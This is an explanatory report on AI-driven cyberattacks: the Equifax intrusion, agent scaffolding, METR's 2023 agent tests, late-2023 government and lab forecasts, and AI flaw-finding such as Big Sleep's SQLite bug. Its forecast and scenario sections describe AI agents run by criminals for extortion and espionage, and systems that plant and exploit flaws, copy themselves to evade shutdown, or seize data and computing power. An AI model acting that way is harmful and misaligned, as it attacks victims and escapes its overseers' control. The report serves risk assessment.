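# AI-driven cyberattacks: what was expected in late 2023 and what AI agents had done by the end of 2025

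## What are the stages of a cyberattack, and what can an AI agent do in them?

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system without its owner's permission, or to put it out of action, usually to steal information, extort money or cause damage. Attackers range from criminals and foreign intelligence services to hobbyists. Most of the work consists of typing a command, reading the output and deciding what to type next. In 2023 developers began letting language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, issue commands and read the results. Late that year governments and AI laboratories warned that attacks would become faster and that unskilled people would be able to carry them out. Judging whether that has happened requires knowing how an ordinary attack works and which parts of an attack were done by an AI system and which by a person.

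### An ordinary intrusion

Most intrusions follow the same sequence: reconnaissance (finding out what the target runs and where it is weak), initial access (getting into a first machine), movement through the network, and then collecting and removing data, or causing damage. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), divides the sequence slightly differently, into survey, delivery, breach and "affect", which covers everything after the break-in.

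The 2017 theft from Equifax, one of the three large American companies that compile people's credit histories, went through all of these stages. The fullest public account is *Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO used Equifax's documents and interviews with Equifax staff but did not test the company's security itself, so the account relies largely on the company's own information.

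A cyberattack starts with reconnaissance. On 8 March 2017 a US government team published a warning about a vulnerability in Apache Struts, a common free toolkit for building web applications. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets an attacker do something the owner did not allow. This one let an outsider run commands on the affected machine. Two days after the warning, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems for the vulnerability and found it on the server behind the website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports.

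For initial access, the attackers needed an exploit, which is code or a sequence of steps that makes use of a vulnerability. They had a ready-made one from a source nobody has identified. They got in, confirmed that they could run commands, and took nothing. The theft began on 13 May, in what Equifax officials described as a separate incident.

Equifax could have fixed the flaw by then. It was known and a fix existed, but the company had sent the warning to an out-of-date mailing list, and its own scan a week later missed the affected server. A zero-day, by contrast, is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists. NCSC put the price of a zero-day at hundreds of thousands of pounds in 2016. Zero-days also lose their value quickly, because once one becomes public, other attackers turn it into a reusable tool, sometimes within days. Even capable attackers usually try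 off-the-shelf tools first. AI could therefore help an attacker either by finding flaws that nobody knows about or by exploiting known ones before the owner installs the fix.

Once inside, the attackers searched the databases connected to the website and found usernames and passwords that Equifax had left unencrypted. Stolen credentials are often better than an exploit, because a login with a valid password looks like ordinary work. The attackers used these credentials to get from the 3 databases behind the website into 48 others unrelated to it. Moving from the first compromised machine to others in the same network is called lateral movement, and it worked here because Equifax had not isolated its databases from one another.

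To collect the data, the attackers ran about 9,000 database queries, only some of which returned personal data. They removed the data in small portions through encrypted connections that resembled normal web traffic. Equifax owned a device that should have inspected this traffic, but the device needed a digital certificate that had expired about ten months before the breach. The attack lasted about 76 days, and the attackers reached records on at least 145.5 million people. In February 2020, the US Justice Department charged four members of the Chinese military with the attack (Setzer, 2020, *U.S. Indicts Four Chinese Military Hackers in Equifax Breach*).

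The attackers needed very little brilliance. They matched a published flaw to a server, tried passwords they had found, and looked through many tables to see what was in them. This was patient clerical work, which is a large part of why people expected AI to be good at it.

### Adviser, code writer, operator

An AI system can enter this sequence in three roles, and reports of "AI-powered" attacks often run them together.

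An AI acting as an adviser answers questions, while a person carries out every step of the attack. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, described models that could suggest attack techniques, criticise a plan or look up information about a target. The paper judged the uplift (how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it) to be limited at that point, because the models often made things up or gave unhelpful answers.

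As a code writer, the model produces a program that a person then uses. The same paper mentioned viruses that change their form to avoid detection, and users of hacking forums who claimed that ChatGPT helped them rewrite malware in other programming languages. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, later reported that a criminal with only basic coding skills was selling AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. AI helped the seller considerably, but people still had to deploy the ransomware, and no AI system acted on a victim's network on its own.

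An AI operator runs the tools itself. In the same August 2025 publication, Anthropic described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, its agent for programming work. It wrote that criminals were now using models to perform attacks, not just to advise on how to carry them out.

What turns an adviser into an operator is a fairly modest piece of software. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or visit a website. Scaffolding is the code around the model that gives it tools and memory and passes it tasks in sequence, and the model and scaffolding together make an AI agent. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, set out the loop that their own test agents ran:

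1. The scaffolding sends the model a goal and a list of the actions available to it, such as running a command or opening a web page.
2. The model writes out some reasoning and then names its next action.
3. The scaffolding carries out that action on a real or virtual computer.
4. It adds the action and its result to the text that the model sees, and the loop starts again.

More elaborate scaffolding lets the model hand a subtask to a new copy of itself, which starts with an empty history and reports back. Nobody has to write a prompt for each step. The quality of the scaffolding matters a good deal. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), outside groups have reportedly used scaffolding to bring out stronger cyber skills in some models than pre-release tests had measured. A test result therefore applies to a model with particular scaffolding,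 and the same model may do better if somebody else builds better scaffolding.

An agent of this sort can in principle take part in every stage of the Equifax intrusion, because the tasks consist of reading and writing text. It can read the output of a scan and pick out the server with the flawed software, adapt an existing exploit, try to log in to the neighbouring databases with a password it has found, and sort through what 9,000 queries return. The evidence on how well agents do these tasks has changed fast. In September 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that AI had improved every layer of offensive operations, naming reconnaissance, tool development, exploitation and data processing, which together cover nearly the whole sequence. That is one company's view, drawn from the cases it investigated and chose to publish.

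Automated attacks are much older than AI agents. A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine without a human operator, but it only repeats the steps its author built in and stops where they fail. An AI agent chooses its next step based on the result of the last one, so it can get past an obstacle that nobody foresaw.

### Who does the work and who decides

Calling an attack "90% autonomous" may mean that the AI did most of the hands-on work or that it made most of the decisions. Share of execution is how much of the hands-on work the AI does, measured by effort, time or number of actions. Decision authority is the power to choose the target and approve each escalation.

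Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to attack a credit company. The criminal spends six hours choosing the company, reading the agent's summaries and approving four steps, including the break-in and the move to further databases. The agent issues 9,000 queries in two hours. It performs more than 99.9% of the actions but accounts for only a quarter of the time spent, and the criminal keeps decision authority throughout. If the criminal instead told the agent to find a company worth robbing and rob it, with no further involvement, the agent's share of the actions would barely change, but the agent would choose the victim and decide on every escalation.

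Real cases fall between these, and a person who approves every request without reading it has only formal authority. Most of the argument over GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the group behind an espionage campaign it detected in September 2025, arises because some people mean one of the two quantities and others mean the other.

Neither quantity shows whether the AI was under control. In both versions of the robbery the agent did what its user wanted, so both are misuse, which is harm that people direct an AI system to do. Loss of control is harm done by an AI system acting against or beyond its operators' instructions. The UK government paper puts the two under separate headings, and Bengio and colleagues likewise class cyberattacks as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction.

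Misuse and loss of control can overlap. The British paper pointed out that a malicious person could deliberately give a system a goal, such as self-preservation, that leads it to escape human control. Both can also occur in one operation. If a criminal tells an agent to break into one company and it goes on to break into a second that the criminal never mentioned, the first break-in is misuse and the second is loss of control. They need different remedies, because banning malicious customers doesn't stop an agent from exceeding a well-meaning customer's instructions.

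### How much damage is catastrophic

Checking the 2023 warnings of catastrophe requires a numerical threshold. In this report, a cyberattack is catastrophic if it causes mass deaths or economic losses of at least tens of billions of dollars. The natural comparison is NotPetya, malware that crippled government and business computers in Ukraine in June 2017 and then spread around the world. In February 2018, the White House blamed Russia for the attack and said it had caused billions of dollars in damage across Europe, Asia and the Americas (Insurance Journal, 2018). Russia denied responsibility.

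The usual estimate of global losses from NotPetya is more than $10 billion, but it is uncertain. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in a legal reference work from NATO's cyber defence centre, gives this figure. Companies themselves announced far smaller losses. A tally reported by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) had reached $1.2 billion and was still rising, and CFR thought the real costs were probably much higher. Part of the gap may be due to damage in Ukraine, which would be less likely to appear in multinationals' quarterly accounts. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) put the shipping company Maersk's loss at $300 million, but also cited an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine.

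A state launched NotPetya in 2017 without a language model. If the attack did $10 billion in damage, it reached about half the threshold, since "tens of billions" means at least $20 billion. An attack could also meet the threshold by killing a great many people. The theft of 145 million people's records does not qualify on the number of victims alone.

### What agents could do at the end of 2023

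The best public measurement from that time is a December 2023 paper by Kinniment and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They tested how close agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation", which means earning money, buying computing power, installing copies of themselves on new machines, and changing strategy when one failed. They built four agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each of them 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files. One of the hardest was to carry out a complete phishing attack on a real student who had agreed to take part, using a deceptive email to trick the student into giving up a login.

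The agents mostly worked alone. A human overseer watched each run, checked any action that would affect the outside world before it went ahead, and repaired faults in the tools. In rare cases the overseer stopped an action and simulated its result. When the model refused, the overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence in which it agreed, to test what the agents were able to do. The overseer did this ten times in the phishing run, for about 6% of the agent's actions.

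Nine of the 48 runs succeeded. All four agents found the password, and some made a phone call through an online service, looked up a figure on Wikipedia or listed the day's most-read BBC articles. The best agent completed four of the twelve tasks, and no agent completed any of the other eight.

The phishing run shows how the agents failed. The agent made a sensible plan and took more than a hundred actions, but it researched a different person with the same name as its target and based its email on that person's life. It then built a copy of the university's login page that would have fooled nobody, and ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong button on a web-hosting site. The agents often got stuck in such loops, invented results and misread error messages. They also frequently failed to pass on account credentials when they handed a subtask to a copy of themselves. This weakness matters because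 the Equifax attackers got from 3 databases to 51 by finding passwords in one place and using them in another.

The paper offers limited evidence about cyberattacks, because only the phishing task was an attack and no task asked an agent to exploit a software flaw. Kinniment and colleagues were confident that these agents were far from replicating on their own. They also thought it highly unlikely that casual users of the same models could come close without access to fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). They were much less sure about future agents. They thought better scaffolding or fine-tuning might reduce faults such as loops and invented answers, and the released version of GPT-4 had already completed a few more tasks than an earlier version with less fine-tuning. They wrote that their tests gave no good assurance about a next generation of models trained with perhaps a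 hundred times the effective computing power.

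## What did people expect of AI cyberattacks in late 2023?

The agents that METR tested in 2023 got stuck in loops and could not build a convincing login page, so warnings about AI cyberattacks at the time were mostly about systems that did not exist yet. Some warnings included a date and a probability. Others described what could happen without saying when, so events up to the end of 2025 cannot prove them wrong.

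Most of the forecasts that gave a date came from the British government. On 1 and 2 November 2023, it hosted governments, AI companies and researchers at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

### The British forecast to 2025

Officials published several papers in October 2023 to prepare for the summit. One of them, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, drew on intelligence assessments as well as public research. It concluded that generative AI, meaning systems that create new text, images or other content, was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025".

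"Unlikely" has a numerical meaning here. British government analysts use a fixed scale, the probability yardstick, which ties each expression to a range:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The officials therefore saw a 25–35% chance of fully automated hacking by 2025, which is much higher than many readers would guess from the wording. Such a forecast is also hard to refute. The midpoint of the officials' range is 30%, and a doubter might have said 5%. If full automation did not arrive, the outcome would favour the doubter's forecast by only about 1.4 to 1, because the doubter gave that outcome a 95% chance and the officials gave it 70%. If it did arrive, the outcome would favour the officials'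 forecast by 6 to 1.

It is less clear what would count as full automation, because the officials did not define it. An agent that attacks a target a person chose would qualify if hacking means only the hands-on work, but not if it also includes the authority to make decisions.

The deadline is also ambiguous. Strictly, "by 2025" means before 1 January 2025. Elsewhere in the paper, the officials wrote of "the next 18 months", which from October 2023 runs to April 2025. A generous reading would include all of 2025. Only that reading covers the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025.

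The officials thought AI could already make intrusions faster, more effective and larger in scale by tailoring phishing messages or replicating malware. They considered experiments in using AI to find vulnerabilities and evade detection much less mature. A fully automated attack would probably need to do both, unless it kept to known flaws and poorly monitored targets.

The officials were far more confident about unskilled attackers, saying that generative AI would "almost certainly" (at least 95% on the yardstick) let them carry out attacks that had been beyond them. A handful of beginners doing so would be enough to make the forecast correct, and the officials did not estimate how many there would be or how much damage they would do.

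The officials expected criminals to adopt AI about as fast as everybody else, with a few groups adopting it earlier. They thought it highly likely that criminals' use of AI would make fraud, ransomware and data theft more frequent and more sophisticated. But they thought criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in creating novel malware with AI before 2025. That phrase is a comparison and isn't one of the yardstick's terms, so it gives no probability. The officials also did not explain what makes malware novel. Ransomware that AI writes from scratch is new code, but it may do exactly what older ransomware did.

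Overall, the paper judged that AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, but that it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some. It also predicted that threats nobody had anticipated would almost certainly appear. This was sensible advice, but almost nothing could have proved it wrong as a forecast. The paper left out military uses of AI and focused on criminals, terrorists and lone individuals, so it contains little about espionage by states.

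The discussion at the summit itself was calmer. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) is a set of summaries that the organisers discussed with the chair of each session. According to it, participants in the session on misuse concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people. They expected this help to grow as models became more capable and easier to obtain. The two British documents are compatible, because someone can be almost certain that beginners will gain something from AI without expecting them to gain a lot.

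### A forecast for each kind of attacker

Three months later, on 24 January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a much more detailed assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. It looked two years ahead, to January 2026, so its forecast covers almost exactly the same period as the record to the end of 2025. NCSC's analysts used the same measure and also had access to classified intelligence.

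Their main forecast was that AI would almost certainly increase the number of cyberattacks and make them more damaging. They expected this to come from improvements to existing methods. They then estimated how much AI would help each kind of attacker with each kind of task. Their ratings, from lowest to highest, were "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

| Task | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Novice criminals, hackers-for-hire and activists |
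|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Removing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

On this view, AI would help most at the start and end of an intrusion, and little in between. It would write phishing emails without the spelling mistakes that used to give them away, and after the break-in it would summarise what the attackers had found and pick out the valuable parts. In a repeat of the Equifax theft, AI would help the attackers decide which tables were worth taking, but would hardly help them get from the first 3 databases to the other 48. The prediction about lateral movement is the boldest in the table, and an agent that moved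 through a network mostly by itself would be strong evidence against it.

The analysts thought that writing malware, developing exploits and finding vulnerabilities would still depend on human experts in the near term. They thought AI would probably make those experts more efficient, but that it was highly likely that only attackers who were already capable would benefit. This seems hard to reconcile with the table, where novices gain more from AI in malware and exploits than organised criminals do. Perhaps the analysts meant that novices would get better at using ordinary tools while only experts would build advanced ones, but they did not say so.

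The NCSC analysts wrote that AI could generate malware that could get past current security filters only if somebody trained it on good examples of exploits. They saw a realistic possibility (40–50%) that highly capable states had collections of malware large enough for this. Novices and most criminals did not have the data, expertise or money. The analysts therefore thought it highly likely that the more sophisticated uses of AI would stay with well-resourced attackers, and unlikely (25–35%) that anyone would achieve the more advanced uses before 2025.

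This reasoning is sound for an attacker who has to train a specialised model. It is weaker if a general model from a commercial laboratory can already do the work with suitable scaffolding, because the attacker can then pay for access to the model instead of developing the expertise. The analysts partly foresaw this. They saw a realistic possibility that data, skill and money would matter less over time as better models spread, and they were almost certain that capable criminal groups would sell AI tools to anyone willing to pay. But they gave no separate probability for an attack run by an AI agent.

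Two of their other forecasts concern ordinary businesses. They thought it likely (55–75%) that AI would add to the global ransomware threat within two years by helping criminals get into networks. They also noted that attackers were already taking less time to exploit known vulnerabilities after a fix was released, and thought it highly likely that AI would shorten that time further by finding unprotected machines faster. Equifax had about two months between the public warning and the start of the theft, and a company with the same muddled mailing list would have less time if attackers used automated scanning.

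The NCSC analysts based their whole assessment on the assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", their term for systems that transform society, such as one that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. They warned that a breakthrough could have serious consequences for malware and for the development of zero-day exploits. Ordinary progress in language models does not clearly count as such a breakthrough, though someone who wanted to excuse a wrong forecast could argue that it does.

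They wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had made effective use of AI. This test was weak because a war, a boom in ransomware or a bad year for software flaws could equally cause those increases. Analysts need evidence from the attacks themselves to tell AI's contribution apart from other causes.

### Stories set in 2030

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) includes five scenarios for the world in 2030. The government's science office consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. "Frontier AI" was the government's term for the most capable general-purpose models.

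Cyberattacks matter most in the scenario "Unpredictable advanced AI". For most of the 2020s, AI improves steadily but still needs human supervision. Late in the decade, independent open-source developers combine several AI systems into agents that can plan, set their own sub-goals and learn to use unfamiliar software. Within weeks, a few quick-moving users do a lot of damage, some of them deliberately. AI attacks on infrastructure and public services become significantly more frequent and severe. Governments use the new methods against one another, and groups of countries begin to come into conflict.

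The agents in this story also seize other people's data and computing power to finish their tasks. Most users try to prevent this, but some fail. These seizures are a loss of control in the sense used here, and they happen in the same few months as the deliberate attacks and involve the same software.

A quiet 2025 is consistent with this scenario, because the breakthrough comes only at the end of the decade. The science office also wrote that scenarios are not predictions. It wanted policymakers to practise on difficult cases, so it left out largely benign futures and included no new government measures in the scenarios. That all five are troubling is therefore not evidence of how likely trouble was.

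In "AI 'Wild West'", another of the stories, AI gets only moderately better, but so many people misuse it that authorities cannot keep up. Companies lose trade secrets on a large scale, and cyberattacks and fraud begin to overwhelm organisations. A large volume of cheap, competent crime could do serious economic harm without autonomous agents, even with a person in charge of every attack.

In its main discussion paper for the summit, the UK government wrote that AI developments "may result in" systems that carry out their own cyberattacks on the internet. It was particularly concerned about agents that copy themselves and agents that improve their own exploits. It added that defences that rely on people would become less effective because AI systems act faster than people. It did not say when any of this would happen.

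### How an attack could become a catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gave the fullest account of how cyberattacks might lead to disaster. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside wrote it for a general audience while working at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation.

According to the paper, AI tools could make cyberattacks cheaper and more effective by finding more of a target's critical flaws, working out new ways in, and running millions of attempts at once. Attacks could also cause physical damage. Computers control pumps, valves and generators, so an attacker who takes over the computers can make parts overheat or lock a valve until the pressure causes an explosion. The paper's example is the 2015 attack in which a Russian military unit broke into Ukraine's power grid and left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours.

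The paper also warned that AI cyberattacks could lead to war. Attacks on infrastructure take skills that perhaps only states have, and states hold back because the victim may treat the attack as an act of war. If AI helped attackers hide who they were, they would have less to fear, and the victim might strike back at the wrong country. Automatic defences could also escalate a conflict. According to a 2014 leak, the US National Security Agency was developing a system called MonsterMind to detect and block attacks automatically, and there were suggestions that it might one day strike back without a human decision. If several countries had such systems, a false alarm could set off a rapid exchange of attacks before anyone could stop it. The paper called this a "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs wiped out a trillion dollars of value within minutes.

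Each step in the argument is possible, but the later steps have less support. The Ukrainian blackout lasted hours and was far from catastrophic. The paper said that attacks with AI could be "even more devastating", but it didn't show what would make a blackout last weeks instead of hours. Its point about blame is stronger, since identifying attackers was slow long before AI agents. The United States took more than two years after the Equifax theft to charge anybody.

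Hendrycks and colleagues warned that if AI strengthens attacks more than defences, cyberattacks could become more common and open another route to large-scale conflict. They said it was unclear whether AI would help attackers more than defenders.

They also told a fictional story about a company with a poor attitude to safety. An inexperienced hacker uses the company's model to attack a large bank. He fails, but gets further than any hacker before him. The company blocks the particular kind of help he received but changes nothing fundamental. It then releases a more powerful model, and within a month terrorists have used it to break into government systems and steal nuclear and biological secrets. The first incident looks reassuring because the attack failed and the company blocked the help the hacker had used. The absence of a catastrophe could therefore mean either that the danger is small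 or that it has not yet arrived, and we cannot tell which from the number of failed attacks alone.

The paper also considered AI systems that pursue goals of their own against human interests. Such a system could steal money through cyberattacks, as North Korea already did, or copy itself to poorly monitored data centres where it would be hard to remove. The paper compared such systems with ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody built on GPT-4 in 2023 and told to "destroy humanity". ChaosGPT looked up nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but it could not hack computers or plan far ahead.

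Hendrycks and colleagues gave no probability for any of these cyber scenarios. They called the help that AI could give to malicious people one of the gravest threats of "the coming decades", and wrote that estimates varied on when the risks might become catastrophic. They aimed to ask what could go wrong, and warned that some of their scenarios were more likely than others and that some could not happen together.

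### Flaws that an AI system plants for itself

A group of 24 researchers published a short paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, in October 2023 (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). The group included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They were mainly worried about a different danger, that people would lose control of AI systems.

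They pointed out that AI assistants were already helping to write a large share of the world's computer code. A later, more autonomous system could put vulnerabilities into the code it wrote and later exploit them. It would hold a zero-day from the moment the software went into use, without having to search for accidental flaws as ordinary attackers do. They thought it could in this way gain control of the computers behind communications, banking, supply chains, armies and governments. It could also copy itself from server to server like a worm, so switching off one machine would achieve little.

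For this to happen, the system would need undesirable goals. A malicious person might give it such goals, or its developers might do so by accident, since nobody knew how to make an AI system's behaviour reliably match complex human values. The system would also need enough skill to carry out its plan while people tried to stop it. If both conditions held, according to the paper, humans would find it difficult to intervene, and large-scale cybercrime and other harms could grow rapidly. In the worst case, humanity could go extinct.

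The only timeframe in the paper is for AI abilities. Bengio and colleagues wrote that people must take seriously the possibility that general AI systems would outperform humans in many critical areas "within this decade or the next", which means by about 2040. They gave no date or probability for an attack on banks or armies. They also admitted that current systems lacked important abilities and that nobody knew how long developing them would take. A person in 2025 could reject their argument as badly reasoned, but could not say that events had disproved it.

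The UK government discussion paper reported the same worry more cautiously. An AI system that could exploit software flaws might obtain the money, computing power and access to infrastructure it would need to escape human control. The paper called the danger hypothetical and hotly disputed.

### Thresholds in place of forecasts

Other people described the ability that would worry them instead of making predictions. Bengio and colleagues asked AI companies to make "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to take a specified safety measure if tests find a specified dangerous ability in a model. They also wanted regulators to test whether models could break into computer systems before the models were released.

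Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defined a class of powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security. One example was a model that could enable powerful cyberattacks through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against a wide range of targets, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The order required companies that trained the very largest models to report to the government on their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

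In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models. The framework had four levels of cybersecurity risk. The highest, "Critical", was for a model that could develop exploits for well-defended systems and attack them without human intervention, including by new methods. OpenAI said it would stop developing any model that remained at this level even with safeguards.

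Neither document includes a prediction of when such a model would exist, but both show that informed people saw danger in a system that could, without help, find a flaw, build an exploit and use it. A model can reach such a threshold without harming anyone, so a year without disasters does not show that models stayed below it.

### Reasons for doubt

Many of the doubts raised at the time are recorded in the British papers, which summarise the views of sceptical experts, usually without naming them in the text. The UK government acknowledged that its discussion paper concentrated on evidence for the risks, so the sceptical case there is probably shorter than the sceptics would have made it.

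Many doubts were about the general abilities of language models. Models did worse when someone reworded a question so that it no longer resembled their training data. They often solved hard problems with simple tricks that would fail on similar problems. They were also unreliable on tasks with many steps. Some researchers thought these limits would permanently hold AI back in certain uses, while others expected better memory, training and scaffolding to remove them.

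Agents' trouble with long tasks matters a great deal for hacking, because an intrusion can take many steps. Suppose it takes 100 steps and a mistake at any of them ends it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 0.6% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 37%. By this calculation, the agents of 2023 were very far from being able to run an intrusion, but a fairly small gain in reliability would make them succeed much more often. Real agents can also notice some mistakes and try again, so the calculation underestimates their success rate.

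Repeated attempts also help the attacker. An agent with a 0.6% success rate that tried a thousand companies would still break into about six. That is enough for a criminal who will rob anybody, which is why the prospect of millions of parallel attempts mattered so much to Hendrycks and colleagues. The sceptics' point about reliability was therefore much stronger for targeted attacks, such as a spy trying to get into one particular ministry, than for indiscriminate crime.

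Some sceptics based their doubts on how slowly they expected human-level AI to arrive. The UK government wrote that many researchers, if not most, did not expect AI to match general human ability within twenty years, and that experts had often predicted breakthroughs that never came. The experts consulted by the government's science office gave estimates ranging from 2025 to 2070 to never. The office also warned that many people who said human-level AI was close had a commercial interest in saying so, and it thought it highly likely that such incentives influenced what people in the industry said.

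This is good evidence against trusting a company's timetable, but it does little to settle whether AI could be dangerous because it can hack. Hendrycks and colleagues replied that an AI system that can hack is dangerous even if it cannot iron a shirt. The UK government agreed in Annex A that a model's risk comes from its particular abilities and how people use them, and that a model could outdo humans at some tasks while lagging at others. Slow progress towards human-level AI is stronger evidence against Bengio and Hinton's scenario, in which the system must hack, deceive people and plan over long periods while people resist.

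Many experts thought AI was very unlikely to threaten humanity's survival. According to the science office, an AI system would first have to gain control of something with great influence, such as weapons or finance, be able to manipulate it, and defeat every attempt to stop the AI or switch it off. These experts saw few plausible ways for all of this to happen. At the summit, participants in the session on loss of control concluded that current models were fairly easy to control, because they needed human prompting, usually failed at planning over time and could do little in the real world. They doubted whether anyone would ever build a system that could largely escape human oversight.

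They also said, as did the science office, that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models. People on both sides could accept that statement because it is true whether the risk is one in ten or one in a million.

Other researchers questioned whether anyone could judge the plausibility of hypothetical future systems, or feared that the subject drew attention away from harms that were already happening. Bengio and colleagues answered that there was no need to choose between present and future harms, because they often share causes and remedies. This answers the concern about attention fairly well, at least where a remedy such as better testing helps with both, but it does not answer the concern about evidence. If no observation in the next ten or fifteen years could count against a scenario, people have to judge it by argument alone, and the experts who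 did so in 2023 came to very different conclusions.

Defenders could use AI too. The UK government thought it highly likely that AI would help them spot unusual behaviour, scan for weaknesses and catch disloyal employees. It also thought defence might fall behind in the short term, because finding and repairing flaws automatically might take much more capable models than existed. Both the government and Hendrycks and colleagues declined to predict whether attackers or defenders would come out ahead, which was the question that mattered most for the amount of damage.

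The most detailed sceptical picture is another of the science office's stories for 2030, "AI disappoints". In it, AI still struggles with multi-step tasks and usually needs close supervision. Semi-autonomous agents exist, but only the few organisations that have overcome the practical difficulties use them. Some people still misuse AI to harm vulnerable groups. Like the alarming stories, this one was not a prediction, but it is specific enough to check.

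### The claims, their dates and their probabilities

Only the two British assessments, Annex B and the cyber security centre's, give both a date and a numerical probability for a claim about cyberattacks. The percentages in the table come from the yardstick.

| Who and when | Claim | Time horizon | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, June 2023 | AI cyberattacks could wreck infrastructure or help start a war | None; "coming decades" for malicious use in general | None |
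| UK government, Annex B, October 2023 | Generative AI fully automates hacking | By 2025 | Unlikely, 25–35% |
| UK government, Annex B, October 2023 | Less skilled people carry out attacks previously beyond them | To 2025, the horizon of the paper | Almost certain, 95–100% |
| UK government, Annex B, October 2023 | Criminals create novel malware with generative AI | To 2025 | "Less likely", no figure |
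| UK government, Annex A, October 2023 | AI attacks on infrastructure become more frequent and severe | Late 2020s to 2030 | None; a scenario |
| UK government, discussion paper, October 2023 | AI systems carry out their own cyberattacks | None | "May", no figure |
| Bengio and colleagues, October 2023 | Autonomous AI plants and exploits flaws to control vital systems | None for the attack; "this decade or the next" for the general abilities | None |
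| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | A model that automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws is a security risk | None; a definition | None |
| UK government, summit summaries, November 2023 | AI's help to less skilled attackers, so far slight, will grow | None | None |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | A model that attacks well-defended systems without human help is a "Critical" risk | None; a threshold | None |
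| NCSC, January 2024 | AI increases the number and impact of attacks | To January 2026 | Almost certain, 95–100% |
| NCSC, January 2024 | AI adds to the global ransomware threat | To January 2026 | Likely, 55–75% |
| NCSC, January 2024 | Sophisticated uses stay with well-resourced attackers | To 2025 | Highly likely, 80–90% |
| NCSC, January 2024 | Attackers achieve more advanced uses of AI | Before 2025 | Unlikely, 25–35% |
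| Sceptical researchers, as the UK government reported them, October 2023 | AI does not match human performance in general | To about 2043 | None |
| Sceptical experts, as the UK government reported them, October 2023 | AI does not threaten humanity's survival | None | "Very low likelihood" of the threat, no figure |

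## How good was AI at finding unknown software flaws by the end of 2025?

The British officials and NCSC analysts who made forecasts in late 2023 and early 2024 did not expect AI to help much in finding new vulnerabilities, and some evidence from the time supported them. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Detecting Security Vulnerabilities* (2023) tested 16 language models on 5,000 code samples covering 25 kinds of flaw and found them only modestly effective.

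By the end of 2025, AI systems had found previously unknown flaws in SQLite, Linux and curl, three of the most widely used pieces of software. People had also used AI to send the developers of such software a great many reports of flaws that did not exist.

### From a suspicion to a confirmed flaw

Programmers already had two kinds of automatic tools for finding flaws. A static analyser reads source code without running it and flags patterns that often go wrong. A fuzzer runs the program repeatedly on altered inputs and keeps any input that makes it crash. Fuzzing is crude, but anyone can confirm a crash by running the same input again. A language model can work out what code is supposed to do and where it falls short, but someone has to test its answer to confirm it.

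Big Sleep, an agent that Google built on its Gemini models, does the testing as well. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's team for finding zero-days, described how the agent found a flaw in SQLite, a free database engine. The team gave it recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that the changes had left unfixed. In the successful run, the agent went through these steps:

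1. It read one change and guessed that SQLite might mishandle a certain kind of database query.
2. It tried to check the guess with a test that came with the change. The test failed because it needed an extension that this copy of SQLite lacked.
3. It searched the source code for a built-in feature that would serve instead, and wrote a new query around it.
4. The program crashed, though from a slightly different fault than the one the agent had been looking for. The agent then worked out the cause, wrote a query aimed at exactly that fault, and produced a report that was almost ready to send.

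SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they learned of it, in early October 2024, before it appeared in an official release. The team behind the AI agent believed this was the first public case of such an agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and attackers can often use one to take over the program.

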